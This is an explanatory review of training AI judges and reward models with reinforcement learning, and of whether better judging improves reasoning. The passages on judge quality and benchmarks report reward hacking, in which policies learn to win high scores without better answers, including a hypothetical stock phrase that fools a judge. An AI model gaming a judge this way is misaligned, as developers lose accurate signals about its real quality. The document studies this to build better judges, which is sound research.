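# Reinforcement learning for AI judges, and whether better judging makes a model reason better

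## The question, and the training methods behind it

Reinforcement learning for AI judges teaches a language model to evaluate answers. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, gives a verdict, and receives a reward when the verdict is right. Developers use such judges to grade other models' output at a scale that human graders cannot match. Several research groups report that training a model to judge better also makes it better at solving problems, and that a better problem-solver then makes a better judge. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, call this a "positive feedback loop". Whether the loop exists is hard to settle, because a judge can raise a model's test scores without improving its reasoning.

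### One problem, solved and then marked

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a small arithmetic problem that can illustrate most of the terms. The problem is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. Suppose a model counts 1 as a prime and answers 78. When it writes that solution, the model acts as the policy, also called the solver. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

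The same model becomes a judge when we give it the problem and its own solution and ask whether the solution is correct. A judge that decides whether a single answer is correct is a verifier. A reward model is any model whose score for an answer is used to train a model or to choose among answers. Many reward models output only a number, but a generative reward model writes out its reasoning ("1 is not a prime, so this total is one too high") before giving its verdict. Researchers use these terms loosely. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats "verifier" as another name for a reward model, and other papers use "critic" for a judge that comments on what it reads.

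Judging can be pointwise, where the judge scores one answer alone, or pairwise, where it sees two answers (say, the 78 and a correct 77) and picks the better one. A pointwise judge can make two kinds of error: rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. The share of wrong answers it accepts is its false positive rate. This rate matters a good deal in training because a solver rewarded for wrong answers will learn to produce more of them.

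A rule-based checker does a similar job much more crudely. It is a short program that extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with 77 or, for a coding problem, runs the submitted code against a set of tests. It has no parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), so there is nothing to train. It works only where someone can supply an answer key or write a test.

### Imitation and reward

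Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model by imitation. Developers collect example outputs and adjust the model's parameters to make each successive token in them more probable. Lambert explains that they leave the prompt out of this calculation so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. To train a judge this way, developers need example critiques that end in verdicts.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts at problems, so it needs no example solutions. A rule-based checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. The cycle then repeats on the same problems. According to Lambert, fine-tuning on examples usually takes one or two passes over the data, while RLVR takes hundreds or thousands.

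The same reinforcement learning method can train a model to solve problems or to judge solutions, and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions. In the solving version, each training item is a mathematics problem with a reference answer, and the model earns its reward by reaching that answer. In the judging version, each item is a problem, a solution the model itself wrote, and a label marking the solution correct or incorrect. The model earns its reward when its verdict matches the label. This is judge-only training, because the model is never rewarded for solving a problem correctly. A rule-based checker produces the labels by comparing each solution with the reference answer, so the judge's training also depends on reference answers.

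### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many of these studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model produces a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each output against the average of its group. With $r_i$ as the reward of output $i$, its advantage is

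$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose the model marks the solution that ended in 78 four times. It judges the solution incorrect the first, second and fourth times, and correct the third time. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. Three rewards lie 0.25 above the mean and one lies 0.75 below it, so the average squared deviation is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each of the three right verdicts gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or about +0.58. The wrong one gets −0.75/0.433, or about −1.73.

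The update then raises the probability of every token in the three correct verdicts, including the reasoning, and lowers, with three times the weight, the probability of every token in the wrong one. A cap limits the incentive to move any token's probability far in one update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

If all four verdicts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to GRPO's reward-driven update. Dividing by $\sigma$ also gives extra weight to lopsided groups. With one wrong verdict among eight, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 and the wrong verdict's advantage grows to −2.65. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division for this reason, but it learns less from hard problems that the model gets right only once in many tries.

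### Three ways a judge can raise accuracy

The first route is through shared weights. When one network both judges and solves, every update from judge training also changes the solver. Practice at catching 1 in a list of primes might make the model less likely to include it in its own lists, or it might change only how the model words its verdicts. Chen and colleagues tested this by training a model on judging alone and then counting its correct first attempts at new problems, with no judge present.

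In the feedback route, the judge can be a separate network whose scores or comments guide the training of the policy. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, observe that the main families of reward-based training differ more in what the reward means than in how the algorithm works, so a judge's score can replace the checker's 1 or 0 with little change to the algorithm. The quality of the judge then becomes critical. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also improved when a stronger outside model evaluated them. Training against judges that do not reason led to severe reward hacking, in which policies learned to get high scores without giving better answers.

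Feedback can also come as comments. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a solver that drafts an answer, reads a verifier's comments and revises, earning a reward only if the final version is correct. The verifier's parameters stay fixed during this training. The experiment began with a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. After training with the verifier's comments, its first drafts were correct about 30% more often in relative terms, with no verifier at test time.

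Test-time selection is a different matter. Here the solver answers a question several times and the judge picks one of the finished answers. Take a solver that is right on half of its attempts, and assume for simplicity that the attempts are independent. Four attempts will include at least one right answer 15 times out of 16, so a perfect judge would lift accuracy from 50% to about 94%. Lambert stresses that this kind of sampling "does not modify the underlying model". Take the judge away and the solver is back at 50%. A gain of this sort is therefore no evidence of a loop, because a loop needs a solver that leaves each round better than it entered, with some new ability that could in turn improve the judge. (If developers go on to fine-tune the solver on the answers that the judge picked, the solver does change, and they are using the feedback route.)

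The same caution applies to models that check and revise their own work before giving a final answer. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy both before and after revision. Its smallest model averaged 36.9% on first attempts, against 33.1% for a baseline training method. After checking and revision, the figures were 38.7% and 33.0%. The paper highlights the 5.7-point gain after revision for this model. About two thirds of that gain, 3.8 points, was already present in the first attempts, and the rest depends on the model judging itself at test time.

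### Two halves of a loop

The loop requires two claims to be true, that judging improves solving and that solving improves judging. Both must remain true when the next round starts from a model that has already improved. Either claim could be true without the other. Chen and colleagues tested them separately and found support only for the first.

Even then, the loop might add little. Suppose that each point gained in one skill brings half a point in the other. A 4-point gain in judging then yields 2 points in solving, which yield 1 more in judging, then half a point in solving, and so on. Solving ends up about 2.7 points higher, and 2 of those points come from the first pass. One round of improvement in each skill is therefore very weak evidence that the process can sustain itself.

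Comparisons between different models are even weaker evidence. In their survey, Liu and colleagues tested ten models and found that the better solvers were generally the better judges. Based on this and earlier work, they expect solving and judging to improve in alternating phases. But the models differ in size, training data and much else, and any of these differences could improve both skills. One of the ten, OpenAI's GPT-4o, also breaks the pattern. It averaged only 18.0% at solving but judged mathematics solutions with 75.3% accuracy, while a version of Qwen3-8B averaged 65.8% at solving and 71.0% at judging.

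Repeated rounds are a better test, but what they show depends on what drives the improvement in each round. In *VeriFine*, a recent Nvidia study, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds in which they improved a judge of driving decisions and trained a policy on its scores. The policy's reasoning score, measured against human reference annotations, rose from 60.6 to 71.6. But human experts helped improve the judge by scoring selected cases and settling disputed ones, and the researchers trained each round's policy afresh from the same starting model. The policy contributed to the judge's improvement by supplying new failures for people and software agents to examine, which is different from a solver becoming a better judge as its own skill grows.

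### Why it matters where the labels come from

RLVR has worked well in mathematics and programming because programs can check the answers. Lambert contrasts summing primes with explaining opportunity cost. A good explanation has to be clear, accurate and complete, and no program can check for that. Training on such tasks needs a judge, and in *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed judge limits how far the solver can improve. Once the solver's answers differ only in ways the judge cannot detect, training has no signal left, because GRPO gives equally scored answers in a group an advantage of zero. A judge that improved along with the solver would raise that limit, and if the pair needed no outside labels, developers could extend this kind of training to tasks whose answers no program can check.

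A model that marks its own work seems to have no source of new information. In *CoVerRL*, Pan and colleagues call this a "circular dependency". A common workaround is to sample many answers and treat the most frequent one as correct. When Pan and colleagues trained a small model this way, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, as the model settled on the same wrong answers with growing confidence.

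Chu and colleagues label answers by how they were produced. For example, they assume that an answer assembled from separately solved subtasks is better than one written in a single pass. The training loop therefore uses no outside labels while it runs. But the judge already reflected outside judgments before the first round, because it began as an existing reward model from the Skywork-Reward series. The data behind that series amounts to 26 million preference pairs, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

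## How a judge is trained with reinforcement learning, and what this adds to supervised fine-tuning

Most recipes for training a judge have three steps. Developers first collect answers whose quality they already know, then fine-tune the model on written judgments of such answers, and finally let the model write its own judgments and reward the ones that end in the right verdict. Some groups skip the second step, and their results help separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

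### Collecting answers with known labels

In mathematics, a rule-based checker can supply the labels. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, sampled eight solutions to each problem and dropped the problem if all eight were correct or all eight were wrong.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so many developers reuse existing preference data. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a cleaned part of an 80,000-pair collection from Skywork, plus 8,000 coding pairs and 10,000 mathematics pairs. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 100,000 examples that GPT-4 had scored, so its judge learns to agree with GPT-4.

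Another option is to make worse answers on purpose. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 17,000 real user requests and had a language model write a distorted version of each. They used an answer to the distorted version as the worse answer to the original request, because an answer to a slightly different question usually is worse. They added 5,000 mathematics problems, each with a right and a wrong solution. This method needs no human comparisons, but for the open-ended requests, a label is wrong whenever the answer to the distorted version is actually the better one.

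### Imitating written judgments

A label records only the verdict, so the written judgments for fine-tuning have to come from another source. For RM-R1, the researchers gave a strong model, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correct label and had it write a justification. They used about 8,700 of these justifications for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Zhang, Fu and colleagues instead had a language model check solutions and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict, 15,000 in all. Both methods can let bad reasoning through, because a model given the label can rationalise it and a model checking solutions can guess the right verdict.

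Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, rely on imitation almost entirely. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write several judgments of each item, discarded those with the wrong verdict, and fine-tuned the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter (7B and 32B) versions of the same model on the rest. They also added a penalty that applies only to the token carrying the verdict:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - \log p(\text{right verdict}) + \log p(\text{wrong verdict})\bigr)$$

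The penalty disappears once the right verdict is more probable than the wrong one by a margin set by $\gamma$. Zhang, Cao and colleagues derive this term from reinforcement learning and describe it as a verifiable reward. But the judge trains on a fixed set of judgments from another model, whereas under GRPO it would learn from its own attempts.

The smaller model's average over four judge benchmarks rose from 57.3 to 72.1. The larger model's average rose only from 70.9 to 73.3, and its score fell on two of the four. On tests of problem-solving, the 7B judge improved from 34.9 to 39.4 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, stayed at 6.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and fell from 55.4 to 52.6 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. These results provide little evidence on whether learning to judge helps a model solve problems, because the training data also included general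 instructions unrelated to judging.

### Rewarding the verdict

In the reinforcement learning step, the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the label. For a pointwise judge, the label $l$ is "true" or "false". With $\hat{l}$ as the judge's verdict, Zhang, Fu and colleagues use

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

RM-R1 uses the same formula for pairwise judging, where $l$ is the label for the better of the two answers. J1 gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

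In GRPO, it should hardly matter whether a wrong verdict gets a reward of 0 or −1, because the algorithm standardises rewards within each group. Three right verdicts and one wrong one, for example, get the same advantages either way. Whitehouse and colleagues tried both. The judge trained with −1 scored 2.9 points higher on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, and 6.3 points lower on FollowBenchEval, which has 205. Unless some detail of the implementation breaks the equivalence, most of that difference is noise. Other gaps of a few points on small benchmarks may also be noise, including those that favour reinforcement learning.

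JudgeLRM has a more elaborate reward. The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10, and the reward has four parts:

- **Format:** 1 point for correctly formatted output, with deductions for errors.
- **Relation:** 2 points if the judge ranks the answers as the reference scores do, and −1.5 if it doesn't.
- **Absolute:** 1 point if both scores match the reference exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the two errors add up to at most 2.
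- **Confidence:** 0.2 points if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the reference.

Suppose the reference scores are 3 and 8. A judge that gives exactly those scores earns 4.2 points, while one that reverses them earns −0.5. Scores of 4 and 8 earn 3.6, but scores of 2 and 9 earn 3.8, even though they are further off in total, because the confidence bonus rewards slightly exaggerating the gap. Still, the absolute and confidence terms seem to help. Without them, the 7B judge's F1 (a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses) fell from 75.1 to 70.4 on PandaLM, a benchmark with human labels. Adding a bonus for longer reasoning also lowered F1, to 71.3.

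Pairwise labels can train a pointwise judge too. J1's pointwise judge scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and is rewarded if the better answer gets the higher score. Pairwise labels are convenient because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score one.

None of these rewards depends on the quality of the reasoning, but training still changes how the judge reasons. RM-R1 prompts the judge to write its own grading criteria for a chat request, and to solve a mathematics or coding problem itself before comparing the answers. J1's judges also learned to write reference answers. Although the reward isn't based on these solutions, a correct solution makes a correct verdict more likely, so training will tend to reinforce it. "Judge-only" training can therefore include a lot of practice at solving problems, which is one reason to expect some transfer from judging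 to solving.

### Position bias

Pairwise judges often favour an answer because of where it appears. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first answer would score 50% on a benchmark that shows each pair once, with the better answer first in half the pairs. If the benchmark instead shows each pair in both orders and counts it only when both verdicts are right, the same judge scores 0%, because it is wrong in one of the two orders on every pair. A judge that flips a coin for each verdict would average 50% on the first test and 25% on the second.

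Real judges show a milder form of this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting point for the smaller J1 judge, was tested on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers to questions with known solutions. It was right on about 54% of pairs in each order, but right in both orders on only 30.2%. If the two verdicts were independent, both would be right 29.6% of the time, so being right in one order barely predicted being right in the other.

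Whitehouse and colleagues tried several remedies on this 8B model, including training on both orders of each pair and giving the reward only when the judge was right in both orders.

| Judge (8B), on PPE Correctness | Right in first order | Right in swapped order | Right in both | Flipped or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Pairwise, trained on one order | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
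| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise, before training | – | – | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| Pointwise, trained | – | – | 53.8% | 9.4% |

The consistency reward lowered the score by 0.8 points in the first order but raised it by 4.8 points on the stricter test. On a conventional benchmark, it would have looked slightly harmful. Pointwise judging did better still. A pointwise judge sees one answer at a time, so it can't favour an answer for its position, although it can give both answers the same score. Even before training, the pointwise judge nearly matched the best pairwise one, so the format of the task mattered about as much as the training did.

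Training can also reverse a judge's position bias instead of removing it. JudgeLRM-7B gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped on 84.5% of pairs, up from 77.1% for its base model. Its bias towards the first answer fell from 13.0% to 5.4%, but its bias towards the second stayed near 10%. The net bias therefore went from 3.0 points in favour of the first answer to 4.7 points in favour of the second.

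### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning fails when judging requires reasoning. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with fine-tuning and another on the same data with GRPO alone. On PandaLM, F1 rose from 59.8 to 68.0 with fine-tuning and to 75.1 with reinforcement learning. They then split the benchmark into five categories and estimated how many items in each needed reasoning to judge.

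| PandaLM category | Items needing reasoning | F1, base model | F1, fine-tuned | F1, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 6.7% | 59.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 50.1 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Search and information retrieval | 18.5% | 44.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Everyday tasks | 24.2% | 57.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 |

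Supervised fine-tuning added 15 points in the category with the least reasoning and only 4 to 6 in the two with the most. Reinforcement learning made no difference in the first category but added more than 4 further points in the other two. This suggests that reinforcement learning helps more when judging requires more reasoning, but the data cover only five categories, and the line that Chen, Hu and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuning gains explains only about half of the variation in those gains.

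Reasoning before scoring, rather than reinforcement learning itself, could explain the difference. In the paper's example, the fine-tuned judge gives its scores before explaining them, while JudgeLRM reasons first. The comparison therefore changes both the training method and the order of reasoning and scoring. A judge that reasons before scoring should do better on items that need thought, however it learned to do so.

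RM-R1 comes closer to separating the effect of written reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. Chen, Li and colleagues trained 32B judges and averaged their scores on three benchmarks. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 verdicts without reasoning gave 76.6. Fine-tuning on the same examples with written reasoning gave 79.2, so the reasoning added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning. GRPO on the full dataset then raised the score to 81.2. More data may account for part of that 2-point gain, but probably not much, since using the full dataset added only 0.8 points when fine-tuning on verdicts alone.

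Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is "insufficient" if the model skips distillation, the imitation stage that comes first, but most of the improvement they report on RewardBench came without it. On this benchmark of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, the untrained model scored 85.8. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5, adding better instructions raised it to 90.8, and adding distillation beforehand raised it to 91.4.

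Distillation did help in other ways. Without it, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 95.8% to 92.3%, and the training of a 14B model became unstable near the end. The judgments were also shallower. For example, a judge trained without distillation compared two lists of sickle-cell symptoms and preferred the longer and tidier one. The distilled judge gave accuracy the most weight and identified items on that list that were not typical symptoms.

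Zhang, Fu and colleagues compared a judge with no training, with fine-tuning, and with fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning. The judge, built on Qwen3-4B, checks a mathematical solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion, and can run Python code. They tested it by having it select among up to 128 solutions that a fixed solver produced for each problem. Prompting the untrained model to check solutions this way beat the ordinary model by up to 2.6 points on questions from the Chinese university entrance examination. Fine-tuning improved on that, and adding reinforcement learning with GRPO gave the best results.

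The order is clear, but the size of the gains is uncertain. The reinforcement learning stage used 50,000 further examples, and the comparison doesn't include a judge fine-tuned on that many. *AgentV-RL* also reports identical scores on the MATH500 benchmark (73.8, 76.2 and 79.0 for 32, 64 and 128 solutions) for its trained 4B judge and for the 4B judge in a model-size test it describes as training-free, so one of those descriptions must be wrong.

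J1 is a cleaner test of whether learning from fresh attempts helps. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, used the same 22,000 pairs and the same Llama models but learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on collected pairs of better and worse judgments. On the full PPE benchmark, which covers human preferences as well as correctness, the 8B J1 judge scored 59.8 against EvalPlanner's 54.1, and the 70B judge scored 69.6 against 67.9. On RewardBench, however, the larger EvalPlanner was slightly ahead, 93.8 to 93.3. Together, these studies indicate that reinforcement learning improves judges moderately, often by less than getting them to reason at all.

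### Why a vision-language judge may need to learn reasoning first

The case for an imitation stage is stronger for models that read images. In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) began by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-VL models. The models judged better but rarely reconsidered an earlier step. Pi and colleagues suspect that heavy fine-tuning had made the models' outputs too uniform. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the samples, so it can't reinforce reconsidering in a model that never does it.

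Vision-language models could not supply good examples of such reasoning, so Pi and colleagues used a text-only reasoning model to write examples that teach the form of careful judgment. A vision-language model first described each image. The text-only model, which never saw the image, then read the description and the candidate answers and explained which answer was best. Because descriptions leave things out, the prompt also included a hint about the right choice. Another pass removed any mention of the hint and changed phrases such as "the image description" to "the image".

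Pi and colleagues used a similar shortcut to get the labels. They treated the original answer from an existing dataset as the best one and had a model make the others by inserting errors, such as a misread object or a faulty calculation. They shuffled the order so that the judge could not learn to pick answers by their position.

In Pi and colleagues' tests on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for vision-language judges, the 7B model scored 70.3% after fine-tuning alone, 72.7% after reinforcement learning alone, and 75.5% after both. The 3B model scored 69.4%, 70.2% and 72.2%. On the reasoning questions, the 7B model scored 56.6% with either method alone and 61.4% with both, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning needs some reasoning to build on. But fine-tuning first also caused some judgments to repeat themselves or never end during reinforcement learning, so Pi and colleagues gave zero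 reward to any judgment over a length limit. A limit of 1,024 tokens worked best. LLaVA-Critic-R1 also compares the two methods for vision-language judges.

### What a judge benchmark measures

A judge benchmark measures how often verdicts match labels on a fixed set of answers. PandaLM's labels come from people, JudgeLM's from GPT-4, and those of JudgerBenchV2, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues created, from a majority vote of three language models. A judge can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. JudgeLRM-7B beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on PandaLM, with an F1 of 75.1 against 72.5. But when Chen, Li and colleagues ran a JudgeLRM model on their three benchmarks, it averaged 64.3, the lowest average they report for any judge.

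By 2026 some of these benchmarks no longer separated judges well. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for a range of models on *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to RewardBench. A 32B RM-R1 judge scored 87.1%, below the 87.9% of Qwen3-14B, a general model with less than half the parameters and no special training as a judge. GPT-5 scored 93.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.1%. On a benchmark of human preferences, all four scored between 65% and 69%.

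Judges with similar benchmark scores can give very different results when used to train other models. Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialised judge, and found that their scores on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. They then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on outside tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

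A judge can score well on a benchmark and still train a poor policy, probably because the benchmark's answers stay the same while the policy's answers change in response to the judge. For example, a judge might be right on 95% of benchmark pairs but accept any solution ending in "I have checked this twice". Few benchmark answers end that way, so the flaw barely affects the score. But if a policy trained with this judge happens to produce the phrase, it will soon use it in every answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces.

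Lai and colleagues measured how often judges reach the right verdict for unsound reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge rightly prefers the kinder reply, but only because it has bullet points. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's right verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, so these figures partly measure agreement with Gemini. The researchers did check Gemini's decisions against human ones.

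Rewarding verdicts alone can make a judge more likely to reach the right verdict for unsound reasons. After such training, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 87.9% to 88.1%, but the share of right verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 20.1% to 29.0%. For an 8B model, that share rose only from 24.6% to 25.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the 14B model only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, its accuracy rose to 92.0% and the share fell to 14.6%. Policies trained with the resulting judges also improved more consistently.

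In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) address the same weakness by giving feedback on every token. They first train separate judges for mathematics, code and safety by ordinary reinforcement learning. They then have a new judge write its own judgments, and train it to bring its probability for each token closer to that of the specialist judge for the subject. Across eight benchmarks, this method scored about 5% higher, in relative terms, than reinforcement learning on mixed data.

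Su and colleagues were motivated by interference between subjects, where training a judge on one subject lowers its accuracy on another. They trained a 7B judge on mathematics, then code, then safety. The mathematics stage cut its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. Its accuracy on mathematics then fell from 96.4% to 94.0% after the code stage and to 92.6% after the safety stage. These losses were small compared with the gains, and the judge ended more accurate in all three subjects than it started.

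A reward model's benchmark score can predict how well a policy trained with it will perform, but developers can't assume that a general benchmark will do so. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a test in which each of 17 reward models was used to train a policy with GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

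How well a benchmark score predicts a judge's performance also depends on how the judge will be used. *RewardBench 2* found its scores a good guide for test-time selection. For training a policy, it describes high accuracy as a prerequisite that is "not sufficient", because the result also depends on the training setup. The direct test is to train a solver on the judge's scores and measure how well the solver performs, as *Libra* did.

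## What theory says about when judging can improve solving

Most theories of self-improvement assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one. If that is true for a language model, its verdicts contain information that its answers lack, and training can use the verdicts to improve the answers. Whether it is true depends on the task and on what the model has learned.

### Checking a path and finding one

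Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the idea precise in an appendix to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. They treat a reasoning problem as a directed graph, in which points represent intermediate conclusions and one-way arrows between them represent valid inferences. A solution is a path from the premises to the final conclusion. To check a proposed path, a model only has to look up whether each arrow exists. No lookup depends on another, so a network can do them all at once. This puts checking in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers and can in principle solve such problems in a single pass.

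Finding a path is harder, because the arrows worth following depend on where the earlier ones lead. The problem is complete for a class called NL, and it becomes harder still when some inferences need several earlier conclusions at once. Most complexity theorists believe that neither version fits in TC⁰. (Feng and colleagues also argue that ordinary path-finding probably lies outside TC¹, where depth can grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. That is a mistake, since a standard result places NL inside TC¹, but the argument doesn't need it.)

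This argument is about tasks, and a real judge may not benefit from it. It assumes that the judge sees every step. If a solution is just "78", it has no steps to check, so the judge has to solve the problem itself. The hardness result also applies to a single pass through the network, but a model that writes out its reasoning makes one pass per token and can search step by step.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer can be easier than checking one when many answers are correct. For example, anyone can draw two graphs with different structures by giving them different numbers of edges, but deciding whether two given graphs have the same structure can be hard.

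A model may also check badly even when checking is easy in principle. Circuit complexity describes what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters, but training may never find that setting. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles and had them check their own solutions. The 72B Qwen2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and keeping only the solutions it accepted raised accuracy by 17 points. The 7B model solved 2.1%, and filtering by its verdicts did not help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also suggests a threshold of ability, because small models often turned right solutions into wrong ones when revising them.

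### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues measure a judge by what its verdicts do to accuracy. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of solver $f$, and let $f_g$ be the same solver's answers after judge $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. The generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a solver is right on 30% of its attempts at a problem, and a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 24 of the 30 right answers and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. So 24 of the 38 accepted answers are right, or 63%, a gap of 33 points over the solver's original 30%. If the judge accepted 80% of wrong answers too, it would accept 24 right answers and 56 wrong ones. The share of right answers would stay at 30%, so its verdicts would not help separate right answers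 from wrong ones.

In general, let $p$ be the solver's accuracy, $T$ the judge's true positive rate (the share of right answers it accepts) and $F$ its false positive rate. The accuracy after filtering is

$$\frac{Tp}{Tp + F(1-p)}$$

Filtering therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by $T/F$, which is 4 for the first judge and 1 for the second.

The example assumes that the solver has a 30% chance of solving each problem. If it always solved 30% of problems and always failed the rest, the first judge would still produce a training set that is 63% right, but every right answer in it would be to a problem the solver already always solves. Song and colleagues compare answers to the same problem, so their gap would be zero. Improvement requires informative verdicts and some variation in whether the solver's answers to a problem are right.

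If developers then fine-tune the solver on the accepted answers, and its new accuracy is at most $\varepsilon$ below the filtered accuracy, the solver improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. Sometimes it improves by more than the gap. After one round, the 7B and 14B Qwen1.5 models were more accurate than their filtered answers, and Song and colleagues traced the excess to the models learning the required answer format.

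On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model either knows a fact or doesn't. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. The difference usually shrank with further training. A model at that early stage can't use this advantage by itself, because filtering can only keep right answers that the model writes.

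Song and colleagues also paired different models as solver and judge. The gap was larger with stronger judges and smaller with stronger solvers, because a stronger solver's errors are harder to detect. A loop therefore needs a judge that keeps up with the solver as it improves.

### When improvement stops

If $T$ and $F$ stayed at 80% and 20%, repeated filtering and fine-tuning would take a solver from 30% to 63%, then to 87%, then to 96%, but real judges don't stay this reliable. Song and colleagues tested models from 7B to 72B on grade-school mathematics problems and found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models got more problems right on the first attempt, but fewer right at least once in many attempts. That shouldn't happen if $T$ is above $F$ on every problem. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise rare right answers and settled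 on wrong ones.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with a pair of equations. They use uncertainty as an inverse measure of skill, so lower values are better. $U_s$ is the model's uncertainty about a single sampled answer. $U_v$ is its uncertainty about an answer chosen from several with the help of its own scores. The gap between them, $G = U_s - U_v$, drives both down:

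$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b)$$

Sun and colleagues assume that the verifier starts ahead of the solver, that the solver improves faster ($\alpha > \beta$), and that the force driving improvement is roughly linear in the gap between them. The gap then shrinks exponentially, and improvement stops when the gap reaches $b/k$, which need not be zero.

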